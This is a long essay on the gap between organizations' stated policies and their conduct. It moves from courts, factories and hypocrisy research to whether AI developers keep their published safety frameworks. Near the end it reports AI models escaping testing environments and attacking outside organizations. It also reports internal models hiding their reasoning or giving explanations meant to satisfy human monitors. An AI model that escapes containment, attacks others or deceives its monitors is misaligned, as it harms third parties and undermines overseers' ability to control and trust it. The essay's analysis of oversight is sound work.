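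They tested the theory on a random sample of about a thousand federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999 and found that deference increased over the period. Deference was most likely when the employee had little power and when the legal claim depended on something a judge could not directly observe. The last finding resembles what Meyer and Rowan expected of schools.

The law sometimes refers to such structures. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled that an employer can defend itself against some claims of harassment by a supervisor. The employer has to show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. A judge has to find out whether those procedures work to apply this test carefully, but a hurried judge may check only that the employee handbook describes them.

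In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), Krieger, Best and Edelman found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on such structures. The article uses the same data set as the 2011 study, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also doesn't prove that this deference decided the cases, because a judge who already thinks the employee has a weak case may mention the grievance procedure to make the ruling look more solid.

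The rising trend may also reflect the spread of grievance procedures among employers, which would have given judges more of them to cite even if their attitudes had stayed the same. Written opinions are an incomplete record, since most disputes end before a judge writes one. The sample stops in 1999, so it can't show whether judges have since become more skeptical.

The rulings also can't show how often judges were wrong, because a structure that a judge accepts without scrutiny may still work. But going by the results of Kalev and colleagues, a judge who credited an employer equally for a diversity committee and diversity training would give the training too much credit.

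### Checking conduct and checking documents

The research on factories and the research on courts can both be right if the effect of enforcement depends on what the enforcer examines. An inspector who measures a factory's smoke makes it risky for the factory to report low emissions while polluting heavily. A court that asks only whether an employer has an antiharassment policy rewards the employer for having one but gives it little reason to make the policy work.

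The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for this reading. Factories under both systems faced the same pollution limits and the same regulator, and both systems produced written reports. The reports became much more accurate when somebody measured the pollution again and factories no longer chose and paid the auditors. But these changes were made together, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the repeat measurements. The American and Chinese studies point the same way, but they are observational. None of these studies directly compared inspectors who check documents with inspectors who check conduct.

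The contrast may also exist partly because pollution can be measured against a legal limit, while a judge can't measure a manager's reasons for refusing a promotion. Courts may rely on employers' procedures because they can't see the conduct well. If so, telling them to look harder would help less than it did in Gujarat. The same problem could arise under California's frontier AI law, which requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks.

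More frequent inspections don't always change conduct much, either. Alongside their first experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and her colleagues ran a second in which the regulator doubled its inspection rate at some factories. They reported in 2018 that these factories complied only slightly more often. The regulator was already choosing to visit the factories where it expected the worst violations. The researchers assigned the extra visits at random, and these turned up fewer factories that the regulator was willing to punish.

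## What does an organization lose when the gap is exposed?

Suppose two supermarket chains pay dairy farmers the same low price, but one has advertised that it treats farmers fairly. When a newspaper reports the price, both chains may lose customers. If the public condemns the advertiser more harshly, the extra condemnation is the penalty for breaking its promise. Psychologists have looked for this penalty in experiments, and management researchers have looked for it in share prices and among employees.

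### What makes a company look hypocritical?

In *Corporate hypocrisy*, Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) measured perceived hypocrisy, the belief that a firm claims to be something it is not. They asked people how much they agreed with statements about a company, such as that it says one thing and does another.

In three experiments, participants read one short text describing an invented retailer's policy on social responsibility and another reporting conduct that contradicted it. The retailer seemed more hypocritical when the policy came before the conduct than when it came after. The second order still drew some accusations of hypocrisy, so a company that answers a scandal with a new policy can also look hypocritical.

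The order probably matters because people infer from an earlier lapse that the person has since reformed. *From Inconsistency to Hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018), a review of this research, describes a similar experiment about a student who promoted safe sex on campus radio but had failed to practice it. People made this inference, and so judged the student less harshly, if the lapse came before the broadcast.

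Wagner and his colleagues also found that abstract wording softened the judgment when the policy came first. A chain that promises "respect for farmers" can defend more of its conduct as consistent with the promise than one that promises a minimum price per liter. But vague wording can also let critics count more conduct as a violation, as BP's slogan did. Effron and colleagues describe William Bennett, a former US education secretary who edited *The Book of Virtues* and gambled away $1.4 million in two months. His defenders pointed out that he had never specifically preached against gambling, but his opponents considered gambling a vice that contradicted his preaching about virtue.

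The third experiment tested advance warnings, which the researchers called inoculation because they expose people to a weak form of a criticism before they encounter a stronger one. The supermarket might say that it aims to pay farmers fairly but may sometimes fall short. Such warnings reduced perceived hypocrisy whichever order the texts came in. They are useful to an honest company with a difficult goal, but a company that never meant to pay farmers more could print the same warning.

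Participants who thought the retailer was hypocritical also thought it was less socially responsible, which lowered their opinion of the company overall. But they had no history with the retailer and weren't buying anything from it, so the experiments can't show how many real customers would leave.

A single hypocrisy score can also hide what people object to. *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, by Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, later distinguished judgments of hypocrisy based on a company's deceptive practices from those based on behavior that is merely inconsistent. A supermarket that lied about its prices and one whose regional buyers ignored head office might get similar scores for different reasons.

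### Why is a hypocrite worse than a silent offender?

People punish a cheater more if she has condemned cheating than if she has said nothing, even though she does no more damage. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argued that they do so because condemning a wrong signals that the speaker behaves well, which leads listeners to trust her more. If she doesn't behave well, she has gained that trust by false signaling.

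They tested this in four studies. In the first, 619 people read scenarios and thought better of a character who condemned a wrong, but only if they didn't already know how that character behaved. In the second, condemning a wrong was more convincing than saying outright that one doesn't commit it.

The third study compared hypocrites with liars. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, people had a lower opinion of a character who illegally downloaded music after condemning it than of one who downloaded it and denied doing so. This fits the second study, in which condemning the behavior had deceived people more effectively than denying it.

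The fourth study provides the best evidence for the theory. It introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it themselves. Participants judged them less harshly than ordinary hypocrites, and no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Both kinds of hypocrite are equally inconsistent, so this suggests that people don't dislike inconsistency as such. The admission seems to have removed the extra penalty for hypocrisy, but not the penalty for the act.

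*The Function of Hypocrisy Norms*, a philosophical article that builds on this research, argues that the norm against hypocrisy is useful because it keeps moral signals reliable. If nobody minded hypocrisy, anyone could earn trust by condemning other people, and listeners would soon learn nothing from condemnation.

The same reasoning can apply to a company's policy, which may also earn credit before anyone checks it. Investors, for example, rewarded incentive plans that companies never used. A supermarket that publishes a fair-price policy but admits following it in only half its regions gives up some of that credit. Jordan and her colleagues studied individuals, though, and a company's admission might also attract lawsuits.

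Some cases don't fit the false-signal account very well. Effron and colleagues cite a study in which 75 percent of students thought it hypocritical for a tattooed mother to forbid her daughter to get a tattoo. The daughter can see the tattoo, so nobody has deceived her. Their broader explanation is that people see hypocrisy when somebody claims a moral benefit they don't deserve. Moral benefits include looking virtuous, but also feeling virtuous and having the right to tell others what to do. By this account, the daughter objects that her mother has no right to forbid the tattoo.

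### When do people forgive the inconsistency?

In the model that Effron and colleagues built on this idea, people must first notice that words and deeds don't match, and then explain why. They condemn the mismatch as hypocrisy only if they think somebody claimed an undeserved benefit. A customer who knows that the supermarket underpays farmers may blame a price war and not see hypocrisy.

A record of good works can protect a person whose conduct is open to interpretation but harm one whose wrongdoing is clear. In one experiment, an executive promoted five White employees but not two Black ones. When he privately said that Black people were unsuitable for management, participants found him more hypocritical if he had campaigned for racial equality. When he said that the two Black employees simply had the weakest performance, participants condemned him less if he had that record.

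People are also more willing to accept advice against a practice from someone who suffered for engaging in it than from someone who kept the gains. The supermarket's new policy might look more sincere if the supermarket had first paid farmers what it owed them.

The reasons leaders give for a commitment affect how hypocritical they look if they later change course. In another experiment, participants read about a politician who had opposed gay marriage and then supported it. They thought him more hypocritical if he had first given a moral reason, respect for tradition, than if he had cited the cost of changing government systems. This held even for participants who approved of his new position. The experiment suggests that an organization can look hypocritical even if it changes a policy openly, when it had presented the old policy as a moral duty. This may matter to AI developers that loosen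 a safety pledge.

Organizations may take these risks because they misjudge their audience. Effron and colleagues mention preliminary results from a laboratory study in which people recorded a video supporting a cause, such as protecting the environment, then wrote about a time they had failed to act on it. The participants underestimated how much the contradiction would lower other people's opinion of their character.

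### What did investors do in the backdating scandal?

In 2006, a scandal broke over American companies that had backdated stock options. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose the share price was $20 a month ago and is $30 today. If the company pretends that it granted the options a month ago, the executive can buy at $20 and is $10 a share better off from the start.

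Janney and Gove (2011), in *Reputation and Corporate Social Responsibility Aberrations, Trends, and Hypocrisy*, studied how the stock market reacted when companies' involvement in the stock option backdating scandal came out. They found that a good reputation for social responsibility partly protected a company's share price. But a reputation for good corporate governance (how owners and directors control a company) made things worse. Share prices fell more at companies with governance initiatives than at companies with other initiatives, such as environmental ones.

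Janney and Gove interpreted the larger drop as a penalty for hypocrisy, since backdating is itself a failure of governance. This resembles the experiment with the openly racist executive, whose support for racial equality counted against him. But investors could have reacted this way without any moral outrage. If they had paid more for a company's shares because they believed its board was careful, they would have had to lower their valuation further when they learned that it wasn't. Share prices alone can't show whether investors were punishing hypocrisy or correcting their view of the board.

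How much an organization loses from exposure may also depend on how many others are in trouble. *In times of scandal, corporations are likely to use others' misconduct* (2012) describes a study of 141 companies in the same scandal, in which those implicated early were more likely to dismiss their top executives than those implicated later. The researchers thought that boards used other companies' misconduct to justify their own. The worst offenders may also have come to light first, which would explain some of the pattern.

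Directors faced limited penalties. Ertimur and Maber found that members of the board committees responsible for pay lost shareholders' votes and left more often at companies that had backdated options, especially in severe cases. These directors did not suffer similar penalties on the boards of companies that had not backdated options. A director with seats on three boards might therefore lose one and keep the other two, and that penalty may be too small to make directors more careful in advance.

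### When employees stop believing in the program

Employees may know that a policy is empty long before the press reports it. MacLean and Behnam (2010), in *The Dangers of Decoupling*, studied a large financial services firm where deceptive sales practices had become widespread despite its compliance program (the rules and staff meant to keep employees within the law).

The firm had decoupled the program from its main business, which helped it look respectable to outsiders. But people inside came to see the program as a facade and stopped treating it as legitimate. Misconduct could then spread until it was a normal way of selling, and when the misconduct came out, the firm lost its standing with outsiders too.

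A new salesman might attend a training session on honest selling and then watch his manager praise a colleague for misleading a retired couple. Without the session, he might have thought the manager didn't know the rules. Now that he has learned the firm knows them but doesn't mean them, he may also ignore the next warning from the compliance office.

This is darker than Meyer and Rowan's account, in which people behind a ceremonial structure act in good faith and make things work. One difference may be what the employees want. A teacher who ignores the curriculum may do so for her pupils' sake, while a salesman on commission gains from the customer's mistake. MacLean and Behnam used the case to build a theory, not to test one, and we can't tell what the firm's salespeople would have done without a compliance program.

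MacLean, Litzky and Holderness, in *When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk*, followed this up with a survey of 182 professionals in the pharmaceutical and financial services industries. Where a formal ethics program was more decoupled, people were more likely to see the program as illegitimate, to feel that their employer had broken its promises to them, to be cynical about the employer and to behave unethically. But people who are already cynical may describe any ethics program as empty, and people who break the rules have a reason to say that nobody takes them seriously. The survey therefore fits the theory but doesn't show whether the decoupling came before the cynicism and misconduct.

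Employees also perform worse under individual managers who they think say one thing and do another, according to a combined analysis of earlier studies that Effron and colleagues summarize. Lower trust explained only part of this. Effron and colleagues suggest that staff may also be confused about what such a manager wants, in which case a gap between words and deeds can do damage even if nobody finds it immoral.

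Employees don't all notice the same gaps. In a survey of 1,944 employees at 107 hotels, Black employees saw less agreement between the same managers' words and deeds than White employees did. The researchers thought that experience of prejudice had made Black employees more alert to broken promises. If so, a company that asks only employees who have experienced little prejudice whether its policies work may get too favorable an answer.

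### Why would a company hide something good?

If outsiders punish bad conduct more harshly when a company has promised to behave better, the company's safest course may be to promise little. Carlos and Lewis (2017), in *Strategic Silence*, found that some companies chose not to publicize an environmental certification they had earned, to avoid looking hypocritical. A company that announces its certificate while causing environmental damage invites people to compare the two.

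This kind of silence reverses the usual form of decoupling, because the company has done something good but doesn't publicize it. Customers can't reward what they don't know about, and competitors feel no pressure to match it. In a summary of the research, Carlos warned activists and policymakers that monitoring companies might stifle the practices they want to encourage.

The penalty can deter the wrong companies. Suppose a promise to cut pollution earns $5 million in goodwill, and public failure costs $20 million. The first company intends to keep its promise and would publish its results every year, but the goal is hard and it has a 30 percent chance of failing. Its expected loss is $6 million, more than the promise would earn, so it makes no promise. The second company has no intention of cutting pollution, but has only a 10 percent chance of being found out. Its expected loss is $2 million,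 less than the promise would earn, so it makes the promise.

A large enough penalty would stop the second company from making the promise, but the first would still have no reason to make it. Better inspection would help more, because it raises the risk for the company that is hiding something and hardly changes it for the one that already publishes its results. Penalizing an admitted failure less than a concealed one would also help more. If an admitted failure cost only $10 million, the first company's expected loss would fall to $3 million and the promise would be worth making.

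The research on honest hypocrites suggests that people may make this distinction. But admitting a failure is different from announcing a more modest standard. Huppert and colleagues studied people who took a nuanced view of honesty instead of treating it as an absolute rule. According to a summary by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, hypocrisy hurts people socially, but admitting to moral nuance hurts them more. A supermarket might therefore do better to say "we should pay every farmer fairly, and last year we didn't" than "we will pay farmers fairly when we can afford to", even though the second may describe its plans more accurately.

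Companies may also avoid a good name because they fear how investors will react. Lewis and Carlos (2022), in *Avoiding the Appearance of Virtue*, found that companies sometimes lowered their performance, rather than just keeping quiet about it, after receiving a positive rating for social responsibility. They connected this to shareholder primacy, the view that a company should put its shareholders' interests first. An executive who expects investors to see a high rating as a sign of wasted money has a reason to do less good, even if nobody has accused the company of hypocrisy.

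### Do the experiments apply outside the laboratory?

People who read a page about an invented company learn of its promise and its breach within a few minutes, whereas real customers may have forgotten the promise, or never heard it, by the time a newspaper reports the breach. Still, Effron and colleagues cite research by Ioannou and others in which consumers were dissatisfied with real companies that seemed to commit to more social responsibility than they delivered.

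Most of the experiments also took place in Western countries. *Hypocrisy and culture* (Effron, Markus and colleagues, 2018) compared reactions to an employee who committed a minor misdeed, such as reckless driving, after preaching against it. The preaching led people in the United States, Japan and Indonesia to condemn him more harshly, but the effect was larger in the United States. A multinational company might therefore lose more by breaking the same promise in the United States than in Indonesia.

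Investors, like the participants, mostly know a company through what others write about it. But investors care about future profits, and an empty policy can be good for profits until somebody exposes it. Companies in the backdating scandal faced legal trouble as well as embarrassment, so their share prices are weak evidence of how investors react to a broken promise that was legal.

The experiments are least informative about regulators, who have to decide whether a company broke a rule and how seriously. In Gujarat, the regulator's response depended on how far a factory's pollution exceeded the limit, whatever the factory had said about itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency can't inspect every plant, so it has a practical reason for the lower penalties in its self-audit program, even though they resemble the leniency people show to honest hypocrites.

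## Do AI companies follow their published safety policies?

Outsiders can't yet say with much confidence whether AI companies follow their published safety policies. Researchers have graded the wording of the policies and looked for public signs that companies keep their promises, and a few employees have told reporters what happened during testing. These are evidence of different things. A company may follow a badly worded policy exactly, or have excellent security without publishing anything about it.

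### What a framework contains

A frontier safety framework sets out in advance what a developer will do if one of its models turns out to be dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks, most of which have the four parts in the table. The table's examples come from OpenAI's April 2025 framework.

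| Part | What it settles | Example from OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Danger levels | Which abilities call for extra precautions | A model is at the "High" level in biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. The level above is "Critical". |
| Tests | How the company finds out what a model can do | Staff test for dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. |
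| Required safeguards | What the company must do at each level | At High, it needs safeguards before release and security controls during development. At Critical, it needs safeguards during development too. |
| Who decides | Who can approve or stop a release | An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. |

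If OpenAI's testers find that a new model has reached the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires the company to add safeguards before releasing it, such as training the model to refuse requests for help with hacking. If the safeguards don't work well enough, the company should not release the model. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for stopping a release, and eight include conditions for stopping development.

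Companies define danger in different ways. Microsoft describes its danger levels in words, which leaves it some flexibility, since people can honestly disagree about whether a model gives "meaningful" help. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relies heavily on test scores, which are more definite, but the tests may measure the wrong thing.

### From the White House to Seoul

Companies made broader promises before they wrote frameworks. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. For example, they promised to let people attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming) and to share information about risks. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) described the commitments as some of the first prescriptive rules for AI in the United States, but voluntary and unenforceable.

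The first safety framework appeared in September 2023. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

At least eight of the twenty signatories therefore had no published framework 19 months after the summit. This is one of the few broken promises that outsiders can detect, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document. The missing frameworks look more like policy–practice decoupling than slow implementation, since other companies wrote theirs in much less time. But some of the eight may have stopped building the kind of model that requires a framework.

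### What does the wording commit a company to?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the text of all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria included whether a company stated how much risk it would accept and whether it gave internal auditors a role. The researchers work at SaferAI, which had already helped propose what a good framework should contain.

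The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. No company scored above 25 percent on defining the risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" to describe major steps like pausing development.

Stelling and colleagues based these scores on company documents and acknowledged that practice may differ from them, so Anthropic's 34 percent doesn't mean that it keeps a third of its promises. A careful company would score badly if its framework were short, and a well-written framework could earn a high score even if the company were careless.

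The standard is also demanding, since airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to learn from accidents. To allow for this, Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it copied the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. Most companies could therefore promise much more than they do by adopting commitments that their competitors have already made.

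A low text score means that decoupling would be hard to detect, but it doesn't show that either kind has occurred. If a company says that it will pause development "as appropriate" and then doesn't pause, nobody can show that it broke its commitment. If a framework leaves out something important, a company could also carry it out in full and still end up with means–ends decoupling.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, looked more closely at a single text. They used affordance analysis, a method developed to study how objects make some actions easier and others harder. In this method's terms, a speed-limit sign "requests" slow driving, because a driver can ignore it, while a locked gate "refuses" entry. An object can also demand, encourage, discourage or merely allow an action.

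Researchers who analyzed OpenAI's safety framework concluded that it requests tests in three of 24 categories of AI risk and demands none. The finding that it demands none is partly true by definition, because one of their reasons was that the framework is only a PDF file. By that standard, no written policy could demand anything, including a hospital's rule that surgeons must wash their hands. The researchers also concluded that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with "Medium" abilities to cause severe harm. Their evidence was that OpenAI had dropped the Medium level because that level had played no part in its decisions, which seems closer to allowing such releases than to encouraging them.

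Their analysis of who can overrule whom is more useful. OpenAI's chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or decide without the group. The board can reverse the decision, but it has to choose to step in. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a system at the High or Critical level. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

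A chief executive who rejected every recommendation would therefore still be following the framework. An outsider might reasonably be alarmed by this, but couldn't call it policy–practice decoupling. The more a policy permits, the less it matters that a company follows it.

### Which promises can outsiders check?

A year after the White House commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done. Their answers suggested progress on red-teaming and on watermarks, which mark content as AI-generated. But Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who reviewed the answers, said it wasn't clear whether the companies would have taken these steps anyway.

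Bommasani then worked on a more systematic study with Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, dividing the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. For each indicator, a company got a point if the researchers found enough evidence in documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

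The average score was about 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff, so part of its low score may reflect slow implementation.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a developer produces by training a model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average score as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only 17 percent fits the companies' individual scores.

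A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. The companies never promised to publish details of their security, and they have good reason not to, since the details could help thieves. Some of the signatories develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect. The result for model weights therefore mainly shows that companies disclosed little.

The commitment to public reporting is different, because failing to publish what was promised is itself a breach. OpenAI, for example, did not earn the points for reporting its model's limitations or suitable uses. If the researchers judged the documents correctly, these omissions are small cases of policy–practice decoupling.

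High scores also need careful interpretation. Fourteen companies got full marks on watermarking and related measures, many of them because they made no models that produce sound or images. Meta got the point for protecting children because it had partnered with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The researchers gave credit for steps in the right direction even if a company's other conduct contradicted them. A company could therefore score well while doing little to achieve a commitment's goal, which would be means–ends decoupling.

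Seven experts graded nine AI developers on 37 indicators for a newer review, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They used public material up to June 3, 2026, and survey answers from five companies. WBUR reported on the review in July 2026 in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Has published a framework |
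|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

The index combines evidence about wording, conduct and disclosure, so a grade can't tell us which kind of gap a company has. Its individual findings are more informative:

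- Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models came close to dangerous levels. Rewriting a promise is not decoupling.
- Published frameworks sometimes lacked measurable danger levels, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. These are weaknesses in the text, and they agree with what Stelling and colleagues found.
- xAI had no procedure that linked a breach of its danger levels to its decisions about releases. It could run its tests faithfully and then release a dangerous model, so this comes close to means–ends decoupling.
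- Leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that didn't match their companies' commercial behavior or their positions on legislation. This is organizational hypocrisy in Brunsson's sense, but it doesn't show that any of them broke a framework.

The grades are averages of expert opinions, and each expert could weight the indicators as they chose. The institute also campaigns on the subject. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Readers can check facts such as whether a company has a framework, but a different panel might well have given different grades.

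### Why is it so hard to see more?

King and Lenox used government emissions data, but nobody keeps comparable records of what happens inside AI companies. The companies run many of the tests themselves, on models that outsiders may never see, and decide much of what to publish about the results.

Outside evaluators help, but they depend on the companies for access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and developers, and possible conflicts of interest. The factories in Gujarat had a similar advantage over their auditors before the experiment there. This similarity is a reason to ask who chooses AI evaluators, who pays them and whether anyone repeats their tests, though it doesn't show that their results are false.

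Experts also disagree about how to measure danger. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. A model that refuses to help with an attack in a test might help if somebody words the request differently. So a company could run every test in its framework and still miss a serious danger. This would be ritual compliance, though its staff might believe they had done everything right.

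Even an honest company may not know whether its safeguards work if its models mislead the people who test them. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* summarized an Axios report that drew on more than two dozen sources. Some of the companies' internal models had reportedly hidden how they reached their answers, or given explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. The account is second-hand and doesn't say that either company broke its policy.

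The worst outcomes are also rare. Suppose good safeguards would cut the chance that a company causes a catastrophe from 2 percent a year to 1 percent. Over five years, the company would have about a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe with the safeguards and about 90 percent without them. It will probably have a clean record either way, so a clean record is weak evidence that the company follows its policy or that the policy works. These are the conditions under which Wijen expected organizations to comply with rules without making progress toward the rules' goal.

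### What employees and a breach reveal

Employees can see more than a company's published documents show. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

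Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company was committed to safety and took all security concerns seriously. He said it had internal channels for reporting safety problems, had slowed some development, and was strengthening security in research and testing.

Reporters at the newspaper saw some of the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint alone. But the employees are unnamed, and their emails may not show everything the executives knew or did. The New York Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had described a similar conflict years earlier, in which launch dates took priority over ethical concerns.

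It is harder to say whether the executives broke OpenAI's policy. The newspaper did not identify a clause they had violated. The April 2025 framework called for "appropriate security controls" during the development of models at the High level. A critic could argue that these include proper monitoring, but an executive could reply that other controls were appropriate. The framework also lets the chief executive or a delegate overrule safety advice. The newspaper's report suggests policy–practice decoupling, especially given the contrast between the company's public emphasis on safety and the executives' answer, but the policy's wording makes this hard to prove.

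Independent security researchers told the newspaper that they had found bugs through which they could read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and that the company at first disregarded their warnings. In Wang and colleagues' study, OpenAI had tied for the highest score for protecting model weights because it had published a description of its secure research environment. The two findings are compatible, since the study ended in 2024 and messages are not model weights. But together they suggest that a published account of security is weak evidence of how well the security works.

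Other claims concern models that companies use internally before releasing them. In *We can't trust them completely*, a Fortune article (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". This is their assessment, not a count of companies or models. Missing safeguards would show policy–practice decoupling only where a company's framework required them. OpenAI's 2025 framework required less before a model's release than after it, except at the Critical level, so a company with similar rules could use a fairly dangerous model internally with few safeguards and still comply. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before many employees had access to a model.

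In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked other organizations, including Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had detected an attack, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The New York Times reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed attacks that their models carried out without the companies' knowledge.

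The breach proves that OpenAI failed to contain its models, but such a failure can happen with or without decoupling. OpenAI may have left out a safeguard that its policy required, or been slow to introduce one it had already decided on. Or it may have done everything the policy required and found that this wasn't enough, which would be means–ends decoupling.

The employees' warnings fit the first two explanations better, while OpenAI's later account fits the last one. Its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the incident showed why the company should not rely only on sandboxing, which isolates a model from other computers. A company has an obvious interest in describing a failure as a lesson rather than a broken rule, but different explanations could also be true of different safeguards.

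OpenAI said in the same post that it now monitored its most advanced models in most settings, including all internal uses where a model can operate software tools. If so, it has closed at least part of the gap that the two employees described, though only after a public disaster. The post is the company's own account, and "most settings" doesn't identify the exceptions. OpenAI also wrote that its judgments about whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which still doesn't commit it to consulting the group every time.

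## What happens when an AI safety promise becomes costly?

A promise to pause doesn't delay an AI company's work as long as its safeguards are good enough. If the safeguards fall short just as a rival is about to release a new model, the company has to accept a delay, quietly break its promise, or announce that it has changed the promise. The table sorts five cases at Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the evidence comes from the two companies, which decide what to disclose.

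| Commitment | Cost of keeping it | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: test models every three months (2024) | Rushed tests | Broke it by three days, then rewrote it |
| Anthropic: protect more dangerous models more strictly (May 2025) | Work on safeguards and security | Kept it, after narrowing part of the standard |
| Anthropic: don't train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards (February 2026) | Possibly falling behind rivals | Rewrote it |
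| OpenAI: protect the most dangerous models during development (August and September 2026) | Delayed training and extra computing | Paused training, and seems to have done more than its policy required |
| OpenAI: release a model only if its safeguards are good enough (autumn 2026) | A delayed product | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra |

### Tests that finished three days late

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not fully met the requirements of the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step, so they could have underestimated its abilities. Anthropic concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk.

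The next version of the policy doubled the time allowed between tests to six months. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed work, which is plausible, and a three-day delay hardly matters. But the company still relaxed its own deadline after missing it. Outsiders know about the delay only because Anthropic disclosed it.

### Stricter protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections called ASL-3. These include programs that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and tighter security against theft of the model.

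The written policy largely explains this step. Since October 2024, it had required Anthropic to make the case that a new model was well short of each danger level, rather than wait for proof that the model had reached one. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require ASL-3, but applied it as a precaution. A company that wanted to save money could have claimed that the tests were inconclusive and released the model with the old protections.

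However, Anthropic had made the promise a little easier to keep. On May 14, 2025, days before the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders. As a result, the standard probably no longer required protection against a skilled employee who planned to steal the model for a competitor. Anthropic called this a minor revision. We don't know whether it could have met the earlier standard in time.

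### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. The company replaced this promise in February 2026. The table compares version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) with version 3.0 (2026).

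| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The central promise | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Recommendations for the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| What safeguards must achieve | "keep risks below acceptable levels" | The company's own safety plans are "not hard commitments but rather public goals" |
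| Whether rivals matter | The promise applied whatever they did | Anthropic commits to delay only in certain situations, which depend on rivals |

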